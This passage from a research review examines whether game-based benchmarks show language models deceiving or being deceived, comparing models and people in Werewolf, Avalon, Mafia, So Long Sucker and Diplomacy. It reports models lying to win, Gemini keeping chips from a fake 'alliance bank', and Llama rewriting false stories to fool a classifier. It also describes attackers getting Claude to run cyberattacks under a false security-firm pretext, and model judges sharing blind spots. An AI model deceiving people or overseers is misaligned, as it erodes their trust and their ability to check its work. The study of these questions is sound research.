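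The result for o4-mini, which lost 11 of 15 games to novices, is a better guide to what a plain language model can do. It may have lost by reasoning badly about the quests, so the losses do not show that it was credulous. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example with five players, two of them evil, in which a party of Alice and Bob fails and so does a party of Carol and Dave. Eve must then be good, but small versions of DeepSeek R1 did not work this out.

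The games between models give clearer evidence of credulity. A plain agent running on the largest Llama 3.1 model won less often than the same agent on a smaller one. In the transcripts, good players gave in when evil players asked to join the party.

Human traitors were not consistently harder to beat than model traitors. GRAIL won between 45% and 90% of its games against three kinds of model traitor, and o4-mini won between 5% and 50%. Both systems' win rates against people fall within those ranges. Rahimirad and colleagues still think that people deceive better, because GRAIL was less certain who was evil when it played against people. There were too few games with people to establish whether they do.

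### Training models to resist deception

Attempts to make models harder to deceive can easily make them more suspicious without making them more discerning. Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. When the user claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B then accepted 11% of incorrect challenges instead of 97%, but also only 38% of correct ones instead of 99%. GPT-6 Luna accepted fewer challenges of both kinds, and its ability to tell them apart (d′) did not improve.

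Training has produced better results, at least on lies written by models. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, generated 225 Avalon games with dialogue, along with examples of careful reasoning about who was evil. They then trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on this data. On 25 further games of the same kind, the best trained version named exactly the two evil players in 18. Claude Opus 5.5 also did so in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, and the untrained Qwen in 6 or 12, depending on the prompt.

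Saad and colleagues then tested the detectors on 20 games between people. The best version's final verdict was exactly right in 7 of these games, compared with 4 or 8 for the untrained model. Its F1 score for individual rounds did rise, from 0.43 to 0.58. F1 combines the share of evil players that a detector names with the share of its accusations that are correct.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks. A detector that accused all five other players in every round would score 0.57, because two of the five are evil. Saad and colleagues found that the trained detectors gained mainly by missing fewer evil players. The detectors may have become better at spotting them, or may only have accused more players. Training on lies written by models may therefore do little to help a model recognise people's lies.

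### When the model is the one that matters

Sometimes we want to know how easily a deceiver can fool a model because the model is the actual target, rather than a stand-in for a person. A model may negotiate a price on someone's behalf, answer a company's customers or check another model's work. Saad and colleagues mention attackers who got Claude to carry out cyberattacks by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences. In cases like these, F measures the risk directly, whether or not a person would have believed the same story.

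Even then, it is best to measure a model's credulity in the task it will perform. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the seven models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the models never made the change without confirmation. One of them was Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned nearly all of its correct answers in the first experiment. The much smaller Ministral 3B changed the address without confirmation in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the customer had claimed some kind of authority.

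The agents that held firm had a reliable message to check the customer's story against. Without one, a more suspicious model also rejects more true claims. If a company used the invented model with a d′ of 0.80 to check reports from other AI systems, and made it suspicious enough to accept only 10% of false reports, the model would accept only 32% of true ones. To catch more lies without rejecting so many honest reports, the company would have to raise d′, for instance by giving the model logs or test results that the report's author cannot alter.

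## Blind spots that a deceiver and a model judge may share

A model that is suspicious enough in general may still fall for certain lies because another model wrote them. Similar training may give a deceiver and its target the same false beliefs, the same idea of what honesty sounds like and the same taste in prose. A lie that succeeds for one of these reasons might fail with a person. The term *s* in the extended formula stands for this advantage. Researchers have shown that models share mistakes and preferences, but mostly in tests that used exam questions and product descriptions. It is still largely an inference that this helps one model deceive another.

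### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

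Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score they call CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose that two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 36% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 5%, so c_exp is 0.41. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.49. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.)

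Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark answers to 8,707 questions without giving them an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was the more accurate of the two. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable, so the problem may be larger for current models.

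A judge that believes the same falsehood as the deceiver won't catch it. But these results don't show that a person would have caught it, because some wrong answers seem right to people and models alike. Kim and colleagues came closer to comparing models with people when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair. But part of that correlation comes from the method, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any error in it affects both differences equally.

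Some pairs of models also share many more mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four example pairs on a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. If shared blind spots for lies vary as much, a deceiver's success against one model may be a poor guide to its success against another.

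Shared false beliefs probably matter little in Werewolf, where the main lie is "I'm a villager" and nothing in the training data could confirm or refute it. They matter more when one model checks another's claims about science or code.

### A shared taste in prose

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. They did the same with research papers and films, and had human research assistants make some of the same choices without knowing who had written what. The models favoured model-written text more than the people did.

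*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports that, for some of the product descriptions, five models chose GPT-4's version over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. For these descriptions, the models' choices would have wrongly predicted that people preferred GPT-4's version.

Żatuchin also asked whether each model favoured its own writing. The same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, so the results form a grid, to which Żatuchin fitted

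y = μ + a + b + γ

where y is the share of choices that went to the model's text, μ is a constant, a depends on the writer and b on the judge. The last term, γ, applies only when writer and judge are the same model. Its estimated value was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the test would almost certainly have detected a value of 5 points. The models therefore seem to share one taste instead of each preferring itself. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the answer, but the data are public. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

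This fits the rough check of Costa and Vicente's results, in which copies of a model fooled the villagers it played no more easily than other models did. This also means that pairing different models in a game would not remove the problem.

Other experiments do find that models favour themselves. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favoured their own output even over text that was equally predictable to them, and more strongly when they recognised it as theirs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that controlling for quality and each judge's strictness left no significant self-preference, but that labels still affected scores. In one comparison, the judges' own work averaged 5.16 when labelled as theirs and 4.60 when labelled as another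 model's. Players in Mafia usually go by names such as Bob and Diana, so such labels would have no effect there.

None of these judges had to decide whether anybody was lying. Preferring a well-written product description is some way from believing a werewolf.

### Lies rewritten to fool a classifier

In May 2026, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment comparing how well people and Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024, could disguise lies to fool a classifier rather than a person (*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, 2026).

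The texts came from a collection of personal stories. Some of the writers had described a real event from the past six months, and others had invented a story to fit a summary of someone else's. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text, to tell the two kinds apart. It was right about 78% of new stories. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The attacker, either a person or Llama, received one story that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.
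2. The attacker rewrote it to reverse the classifier's verdict, while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length.
3. The attacker saw the new verdict and the classifier's confidence in it, and could try again, up to ten times in all.

People and Llama each produced 330 of these attack sequences. Pfründer and colleagues dropped 52 of Llama's because a rewrite was too short and 37 of the people's because of failed attention checks. They also dropped the 70 human sequences whose rewrites fitted the original event least well, according to separate human raters. That left 501 sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

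| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

These are success rates for whole sequences, not single attempts. On its first attempt, Llama made 53.8% of lies pass as truth.

The researchers had predicted that human and Llama attacks would each reduce the classifier to guessing, but neither did. Before the attacks, the classifier had an 86% chance of rating a random true story as more truthful than a random false one. This fell to 59% after the human attacks and 77% after Llama's. Llama therefore weakened the classifier less overall, although it was much better at the half of the task that matters for deception.

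Llama's ordinary way of writing seems to explain much of its success with lies. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the stories, 35.4% of the lies passed as truth after one attempt. Telling it to deceive added 18 percentage points. Psychologists associate sensory and contextual detail with real memories. People slightly raised a story's score for such detail when they wanted it to sound true and lowered it when they wanted it to sound false, whereas Llama raised the score by about the same amount either way.

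Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama has no usable model of how liars write, perhaps because its developers trained it to be honest. Alternatively, the classifier, trained only on stories by people, may tend to label a language model's polished prose as true. Under either explanation, the 90.6% partly reflects a match between Llama's style and the style the classifier labels as true, and people may not judge that style the same way.

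The match may not even extend to other classifiers, since Pfründer and colleagues attacked only one. Velutharambath and colleagues found that classifiers that did well on other collections of lies performed near chance on theirs, and concluded that such systems often learn the quirks of one dataset. The human success rates are also uncertain, because Pfründer and colleagues removed nearly a quarter of the remaining human sequences, but none of Llama's, for changing the story too much.

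People did not judge whether the rewritten stories were true in this experiment, but they did in an earlier one on the same collection. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite invented stories to fool either people or a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. When the target was people, they told GPT-4o in the prompt that people would treat detail as a sign of truth, and the human judges did rate the stories for detail. For the classifier, they listed the ten words and phrases that influenced it most.

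| Version of the false stories | Classifier's accuracy | People's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to fool people | 63% | −0.04 |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 51% | 0.36 |

*d* is the gap between people's average ratings of true and false stories, in standard deviations, and is zero if people cannot tell the stories apart. The rewrites that fooled people did not change the classifier's accuracy, and people's accuracy barely changed on those that fooled the classifier. This is the most direct evidence that success against a machine judge may not carry over to people. However, the classifier was far simpler than a language model, and GPT-4o knew what each target would look for, whereas a player in a game has to guess.

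In the same paper's first study, however, GPT-4 Turbo received only a general instruction to make the false stories appear truthful to humans. People who judged truthfulness directly gave the rewritten false stories an average of 6.34 out of 10 and the true ones 5.88. The rewriting also reduced the accuracy of a more advanced classifier, a fine-tuned language model, from 78% to 71%. If fluent prose sounds honest to people as well as to models, some of what looks like a shared blind spot is real skill at persuading people.

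### A model judge reading games by models and by people

A shared idea of honesty would also affect the comparison by Kao and colleagues, who concluded that models deceive better than people. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge named at least one mafioso in 58 of 111 readings of games played by GPT-4o and in 51 of 87 readings of games played by people. If all the readings were independent, the standard test for a difference between two proportions would give

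z = (0.586 − 0.523) / 0.071 ≈ 0.9

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The readings were also not independent, since they came from only 35 model games and 28 human ones. If, for each game, the judge had been right about every reading or wrong about every reading, z would be about 0.5.

Guessing was also slightly easier in the human games, which had fewer players on average. Subtracting the success rates of random guessing shrinks the gap from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8.

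Most of the gap comes from the first day, when the judge had the least information. That day it was right in 11 of 35 model games (31%), below the rate for guessing, and in 13 of 28 human games (46%). On later days, it was right in 62% of its readings of model games and 64% of those of human games.

The human games may also have been easier to judge for a reason unrelated to lying. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) collected them for *Putting the Con in Context*. They recruited players through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $2.50 for taking part but nothing extra for winning. In the 44 games they analysed, 72 of the 421 players never wrote a message, and 69 of those 72 were innocent. A judge that guessed only among players who wrote messages would therefore do better than one that guessed among everyone. Kao and colleagues left out 16 games in which people had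 not played properly, so the effect may be weaker in the 28 they used.

The models also wrote much longer messages than the people did, and more of them. A model game had 269 messages and roughly 29,500 words, against 73 messages and 430 words for a human game. Kao and colleagues considered whether the judge might have lost track of the longer transcripts, and rejected this explanation because the judge did better when it could read more days. But it should have done better anyway, since the mafia kills an innocent player every night. In a ten-player game, a judge that crossed off the victims and guessed among the rest would be right 38% of the time on the first day and 46% on the third.

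Finally, OpenAI made both the model that played, GPT-4o, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. If both models treat similar ways of talking as signs of innocence, GPT-4o's mafiosi could seem innocent to this judge and still look suspicious to a person. Kao and colleagues did not test this with human readers or with a judge from another developer. Their results are compatible with models deceiving better than people, equally well or worse.

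### Whether people could use the signs of a lying model

If models talk differently when they have something to hide, people might learn to notice. The best evidence on this comes from the November 2026 study of Chinese Werewolf by Cui and colleagues. They compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers and left out special roles such as the seer, who inspects a player each night and naturally talks about the results. The wolves used more words of certainty and more words of uncertainty. They also referred more to themselves and to others, and used less aggressive language.

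These differences are too small for a listener to use. The wolves' certainty score was higher by 0.074 per 100 words, or about one extra match with the researchers' word list every 1,350 words, and the platform limited each speech to 240 characters. In a random pair of statements, one by a wolf and one by a villager, the wolf's has the higher certainty score only about 52% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for emotional emphasis is 57%, but that difference disappears when the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence") is excluded.

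People did notice some broader differences. Three Chinese speakers who knew the game rated 392 statements from 0 to 3 on several qualities, without knowing the speakers' roles. They gave wolves higher scores for defending themselves at excessive length (by 0.42 points), presenting themselves as trustworthy (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and emotional emphasis (0.19). A human player could in principle watch for these habits. But the raters never had to guess who was a wolf, so we don't know how many wolves they would have identified.

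Knowing what to look for might help a judge detect deception. In Kleinberg and colleagues' first study, people who judged truthfulness directly could not tell the original true stories from the false ones, but people who rated only detail could, to a small extent. The five models that did better than chance at telling Cui and colleagues' wolves from villagers also had this kind of help, because each had seen two labelled statements for each role, written by the same model. A person meeting a model for the first time in a game would have no such examples. When GPT-4o had the information that its readers relied on detail, its rewrites removed their advantage.

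Even the signs of deception may depend on the language or the method of analysis. Yui and He (2026), in *When AI Deceives, It Looks Nothing Like Human Deception*, analysed 31,479 games in English from the Kaggle leaderboard. Yui, an AI agent, designed and ran the analysis. All eight models used more first-person words as werewolves, as in the Chinese games, but they used fewer words expressing certainty, whereas werewolves in the Chinese games used more. The difference in certainty between werewolves and innocents may have little to do with lying, because the innocents included seers, who have good reason to use words like "confirmed".

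Yui and He point out that people tend to use fewer first-person words when they lie, whereas the models used more. A person or program that relied on this cue would take a lying model for an honest speaker. The models that hedged more as werewolves also tended to win less often (a correlation of −0.64), so the most successful deceivers may show the faintest signs of lying. That correlation could be chance, since it comes from only eight models, and the wins were against other models.

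Neither study included games between people under the same rules, so people who play a werewolf may have some of these habits too. Human listeners might also be influenced by something the word counts don't measure, such as a suspicion that one of the players is an AI.

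## The same players against models and against people in hidden-role games

The Werewolf experiment that Kao and colleagues criticised for its fixed speaking turns comes closest to a crossed design in a hidden-role game. In that experiment, reported in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), three kinds of werewolf played among six AI agents and among six people. All three won slightly more often among the agents, but chance could easily explain the differences.

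### A nearly crossed Werewolf experiment

Each game had seven players: two werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a seer, and a doctor, who could protect one player from the werewolves each night. Each day, the surviving players made one written statement each, in a fixed order, and then voted.

Xu and colleagues tested two agents, both built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The plain agent sorted what it had heard into facts, likely truths and likely lies, guessed each player's role, and then decided what to do. The trained agent started the same way but proposed three possible actions, and a small separate network chose one. The network had learned by playing many games against earlier versions of itself and against other model agents, but never against people.

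The researchers recruited 160 people. Twenty each played ten games with six copies of the trained agent. The other 140 formed 20 teams of seven, and each team played ten games among themselves, ten with the trained agent in one person's place, and ten with the plain agent in that place. Each win rate below comes from 100 games. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference, assuming the games were independent.

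| Werewolf | Wins among six trained agents | Wins among six people | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 61% | 54% | 7 | −7 to 21 |
| Trained agent | 70% | 67% | 3 | −10 to 16 |
| Person | 67% | 66% | 1 | −12 to 14 |

Xu and colleagues report an error for each win rate but do not define it. These errors range from 3 to 8 percentage points, while the standard error of a win rate near 60% in 100 independent games is about 5 points. Using the reported errors or the calculated one makes little difference here. If the reported errors are standard errors, the plain agent's 7-point drop has a standard error of about 9 points.

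The human werewolves serve as a control. If the AI agents had been more credulous than people (the term *b* in the extended formula), human werewolves should also have found them easier to beat, but they won 67% of games among agents and 66% among people. A blind spot that models share (*s*) should have helped only the model werewolves. Between games among agents and games among people, the plain agent's win rate fell 6 points more than the human werewolves' did, and the trained agent's fell 2 points more. With a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way, these differences are compatible with no shared blind spot or with a large one.

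The games in which the same players were villagers are weak evidence that people are harder to fool. All three kinds of player won more often as villagers among people than among agents, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Averaged over both roles, the werewolves' side won about 69% of games in the groups of agents and 64% in the groups of people. That gap is close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. It could mean that people are better villagers than the trained agents, or that they are worse werewolves.

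The trained agent still did well among people. It won 67% of its games as a werewolf and 52% overall, compared with 66% and 52% for a person in the same position. What it learned from playing against models therefore seems to have carried over to people. The three kinds of werewolf also finished in the same order in both settings, with the trained agent first and the plain agent last. We would expect this if games against models can rank deceivers correctly, but the orders would also match by chance one time in six.

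### What changed besides the targets

The werewolf's partner also changed, from a copy of the trained agent in games among agents to a person in games among people. The two werewolves win or lose together, so a weak human partner could cause a drop in the agent's win rate that had nothing to do with the villagers, and a strong one could hide a drop that the villagers caused.

The AI villagers were also better players than an ordinary model. When two players claimed to be the seer, at least one had to be lying, and the sensible response was to vote. The plain agent abstained with probability 0.69 in one such case, and the trained agent abstained much less often. Most benchmarks use villagers more like the plain agent, so the gap between those villagers and people could be larger than in this experiment.

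People also knew which players were AI agents. This could have made them suspicious of a werewolf played by a model, or more willing to excuse its odd remarks because it was a machine. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the persuasiveness of what the agent said.

Roughly half of the trained agent's advantage as a werewolf came from better killing and voting rather than from talking. Playing among copies of the trained agent, a werewolf won 61% of games without the network, 66% when the network chose only its night-time victims and votes, and 70% when the network chose all its actions. Without the network, the agent tended to attack Player 0 on the first night, which an alert doctor could exploit. Success in a hidden-role game does not require language, since an older program, DeepRole, played Avalon without any conversation.

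### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose that a deceiver really wins 65% of games against models and 55% against people. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs n games against each kind of target, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.55, the bracket is 0.475, and n is 7.84 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 375. With 100 games against each, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points is only about 30%. For an 80% chance, the true difference would have to be nearly 20 points.

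Games that share players provide less information than independent ones. Each human team in the Werewolf study contributed five games to each win rate for an AI werewolf. If the results of a team's games had a correlation of 0.1, the experimenter would need 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many games as if they were independent, or about 525.

Testing whether one deceiver's win rate drops more than another's when people replace models takes even more games, because it involves four win rates instead of two. This is the comparison that matters for ranking. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two drops would take about 750 games for each win rate, or 3,000 in all.

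Games between models are cheap, so an experimenter can run thousands of them and save most of the budget for games against people. The win rate against models would then be known almost exactly, and about 195 independent games against people would be enough to detect a single drop from 65% against models to 55% against people.

Small experiments can look more decisive than they are. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI system and a human friend both imitated the same person, and an interrogator had to pick the real one. The interrogator picked the AI over the friend in 7 of 10 rounds, but ten coin tosses would give a split at least that lopsided 34% of the time.

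### Votes by people and models in the same game

An experimenter can get more data from each game by counting who voted for whom. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *MultiMind* with One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a five-player version of Werewolf with one night, one discussion and one vote. Eight volunteers each played ten games with four AI agents, drawn from five kinds that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The person and the AI players heard the same statements from the same speakers, so these games come close to a crossed design.

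The five kinds of agent differed in how they chose what to say. ReAct simply prompted the model. MultiMind, the researchers' own agent, predicted how much each player suspected each of the others and searched for statements that would reduce suspicion of itself. Zhang and colleagues report the average number of votes each agent received per game and how many came from the person. Subtracting gives the votes from models:

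| Agent | Votes from the person | Votes from models |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Belief | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| LLM-instructed | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| RL-instructed | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| MultiMind | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The numbers in the two columns should differ in size, because each game had one human voter and several model voters, but the order of the agents is nearly the same in both. People and models both voted most often for ReAct and Belief, and least often for RL-instructed and MultiMind.

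However, only one of the five players was a werewolf, so most of these votes were against honest villagers. The table therefore measures how well an agent avoids suspicion in general, not how well it lies. Each kind of agent also appeared only about 64 times on average, so even the difference between 0.32 and 0.19 could be due to chance.

MultiMind's lead in win rate nearly disappeared when a person joined. Among AI agents, it won 50% of its games and the next best agent won 42%. In games with a person, it won 42% and the next best won 41%. Zhang and colleagues had retrained its suspicion predictor on recordings of human games before those sessions, and they think this may have made it less effective against the other agents. There were so few games that chance could explain the smaller lead equally well.

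### Evil teams of people and AI in Avalon

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on Avalon, found a much larger disadvantage for AI players. It compared evil teams of people, AI agents, or both, and teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human ones, especially if they were mixed. The abstract doesn't name the models, and it gives no game counts or win rates, so we can't tell whether the gap could be due to chance.

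The mixed teams' poor results suggest that people and AI agents had trouble working together. If the only problem were that AI agents lie badly, a team of two AI agents should do worse than a mixed team. Evil players in Avalon have to decide when to sabotage a quest and when to support a partner under suspicion, without openly discussing either. A person may misread what an AI partner is trying to do even if the AI lies well.

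*Strategist* (2024) contains some evidence for this explanation. Its agent played six-player Avalon with people and won about as often as they did. The human players rated it better than people at concealment but worse at reasoning and cooperation. Such an agent could deceive well when its partner needs little help and badly when the two have to coordinate.

The thesis and the Werewolf study may also disagree less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues' trained agent matched people, but their plain agent won 54% of games as a werewolf among people, compared with 66% for a human werewolf. A 12-point difference would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the Princeton agents relied mainly on prompting, as the plain agent did, both studies point to the same weakness. The trained agent also had a network that picked its actions, so its success is poor evidence about what a language model can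 do without one.

Team structure also matters. In the Werewolf study, the AI werewolf had to cooperate with one person, but each player spoke only once a day, and many useful decisions, such as whom to kill, required little public coordination. In Avalon, by contrast, the evil side wins largely by getting traitors onto quests, and to do that it has to win other players' approval over several rounds.

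### When people can tell which player is the AI

Xu and colleagues told people which players were AI agents, but people may work this out even when they aren't told. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games of Mafia with 64 people. Each game had 7 to 12 players, one of them an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The others knew that one player was an AI but not which one.

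This experiment avoids the objection about fixed turns. The agent repeatedly decided whether to write or wait. Its instructions encouraged it to speak when it had been quiet and to listen when it had said more than its share. The software delayed each message by one second per word to imitate typing. As a result, the agent's timing was close to that of the human players.

The agent's win rates were also similar to the human players', both as a mafioso and as an innocent player. But most players in a game are innocent, so if the roles were random, the agent was probably a mafioso in only about five of the 21 games. One different result in those five would change its win rate as a mafioso by 20 percentage points. The study shows that a small model can take part in a human game without obviously ruining it, but provides little evidence of how well the model deceives.

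After each game, 59.6% of the human players correctly named the AI. In a game of average size, random guessing would have been right only about 15% of the time, so people did much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people struggled to detect the AI. Its messages averaged 11 words and the people's averaged 4, which may have helped people identify it. On a scale from 1 to 5, players rated its timing at 3.2 but its similarity to a human at only 2.6.

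People may get better at spotting AI players with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had middle-school students chat with each other and with an equal number of AI doubles, each imitating one student. The doubles ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and copied the students' slang and interests. The students voted on which players were AI. Their accuracy improved over repeated games, even though the researchers gave the doubles more personal information. The students came to rely less on how a message sounded and more on what they knew about each other.

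A villager can recognise that a player is an AI without knowing whether it is a werewolf. But recognising the AI could change how much people trust it, and this effect could vary between experiments as people gain experience. Researchers could measure the effect by telling a random half of the groups which player is the AI and comparing their votes with those of the other half.

### Human experts and models in Secret Hitler

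Comparing models and people in separate games removes the problem of recognition but creates a different one, because the two groups face different opponents. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, had open models play Secret Hitler against four simple programs, and compared their win rates with those from games between experienced people on a public website. Three of the results were:

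| Player | Wins as an ordinary fascist | Wins as Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| People | 57.7% | 54.5% |

R1 Distill, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, did far better as Hitler than experienced people do, but its 97% is hardly evidence of verbal deception. The programs it played against rated the other players by their actions, such as the policies they enacted, and used a language model only to write their own messages. A lie in the chat therefore seems to have had no way of changing their decisions. Hitler can win by behaving like a cooperative liberal until the others elect him chancellor, and Bauer notes that models are good at being agreeable. The 97% is evidence of that ability.

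The games also differed in size. The models played five-player games, in which Hitler knows who the other fascist is, while most of the human games had seven players, in which he does not. Bauer warns that the win rates are not directly comparable, but also notes that the models' games were about 40% shorter and takes this as a sign that the models could not sustain deception. The different opponents and group sizes could explain some or all of the difference in length.

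Bauer also measured deception more directly, by having Llama 3.3 70B read the record of the game after each round and guess the role of the model playing a fascist or Hitler. A wrong guess or "unknown" counted as successful deception, but mistaking Hitler for an ordinary fascist, or the reverse, earned only half credit. A player could therefore score well because the judge was cautious. Reasoning models scored lower than the others, partly because their private reasoning sometimes leaked into the public chat. Xu and colleagues noticed a similar failure in Werewolf, where their agents occasionally revealed that they were werewolves.

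Such leaks are easy for both people and models to notice, and developers may be able to fix them without making the model more persuasive. Results from models that leak may therefore underestimate how well later versions will do. The prompt can also make a large difference. When Bauer told Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step before acting, its win rate as an ordinary fascist fell about 23 points from 55%. That is more than three times the plain agent's drop when people replaced agents in the Werewolf study.

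Bauer concludes that current models are ineffective at complex manipulation over many turns, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. A score for how much each player's actions helped its own side was slightly positive for three of the five models when they played ordinary fascists, but negative for four when they played Hitler. More importantly, no people played against the models, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have deceived them.

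### Newer models in a game of betrayal

The models that faced people in these hidden-role experiments are now old. A public experiment from early 2026 used more recent models, but its game, So Long Sucker, has no hidden roles. John Nash and three other game theorists designed it in 1950 for four players, who form alliances and must eventually betray their allies to win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a website about the experiment, describes 146 games among models and 605 in which a person played against three models.

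Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest games among models but only 3.7% of its games against people. People won 88.4% of their games. According to the website, AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on people.

The drop is far too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with deception. When a model captured chips in the games with a person, it took them from another model 86% of the time. Two of its three opponents were models, so random choice would have given about 67%. The person could let the models weaken each other and then defeat the survivor. According to the website, people won mainly because of this infighting, rather than because they were better at detecting lies.

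People completed only about a tenth of the sessions they opened. Almost all of those who left after taking a turn did so before anyone had lost, but some may have left because they could see the game going badly. Those who stayed may also have been better players.

The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3 32B won none of the longest games among models but had the highest win rate against people, 9.4%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of the invented deceivers A and B similarly reversed when people replaced models. However, 9.4% is only about nine wins, and Qwen and Gemini usually had different partners.

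People made far fewer captures from Qwen3 than from Kimi K2, mostly because Qwen3 played much less often. Qwen3 accounted for 3.9% of people's captures and filled about 6% of the models' places in the published line-ups, while Kimi K2 accounted for 51.1% of captures and about 55% of places. The website suggests that Qwen3 survived because people rarely attacked it, but they attacked it only somewhat less than its share of places would predict.

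Gemini's behaviour raises a further problem for any crossed design. Against other models, it sometimes persuaded opponents to hand over chips to an "alliance bank" and then kept them. It mentioned this bank 23 times in games against weaker models and never in 16 games against copies of itself. In more than 600 games against people, the phrase appeared only seven times. Either Gemini chose different lies for different opponents, or it lost before it could try this one. Its low win rate against people therefore doesn't show that they saw through the trick, because most of them never encountered it. To compare people and models as targets, an experimenter has to expose both to the same lies as well as the same model.

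## Diplomacy and bargaining: winning against people without fooling them

Meta's Cicero beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, but a later experiment found that it won mainly by choosing better moves. It broke fewer promises and persuaded people less often than its human opponents did, so its wins don't show that it was good at deceiving them. Language models have since bargained successfully with people too, but researchers have rarely counted the models' false statements.

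### Cicero's victory in 2022

Diplomacy players compete for supply centres, the regions of the board that count as points. The countries start out fairly evenly matched, so a player needs allies to get ahead. Only one player can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

Cicero combined a planner, which chose a set of moves, with a language model, which wrote messages to fit them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The *Washington Post* called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". But Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Meta's evaluation looked only at whether Cicero won, and its wins could have come from its moves, its messages or both.

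### Recording what players planned, said and did

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 more games, with over 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the other countries. The people knew they faced a computer but not which countries it controlled.

Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they planned to make. They then marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. The researchers logged Cicero's planned moves in the same way, but Cicero did not label its messages, so there is no count of its deliberate lies.

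The researchers used these records to define two events. Let *a* be a move mentioned in a message, *I* the moves a player intended before the talks, and *F* the player's final orders.

- **Broken commitment:** the speaker promises *a*, but *a* is not in the speaker's *F*.
- **Persuasion:** the speaker suggests *a* to a listener, and *a* is in the listener's *F* but was not in the listener's *I*.

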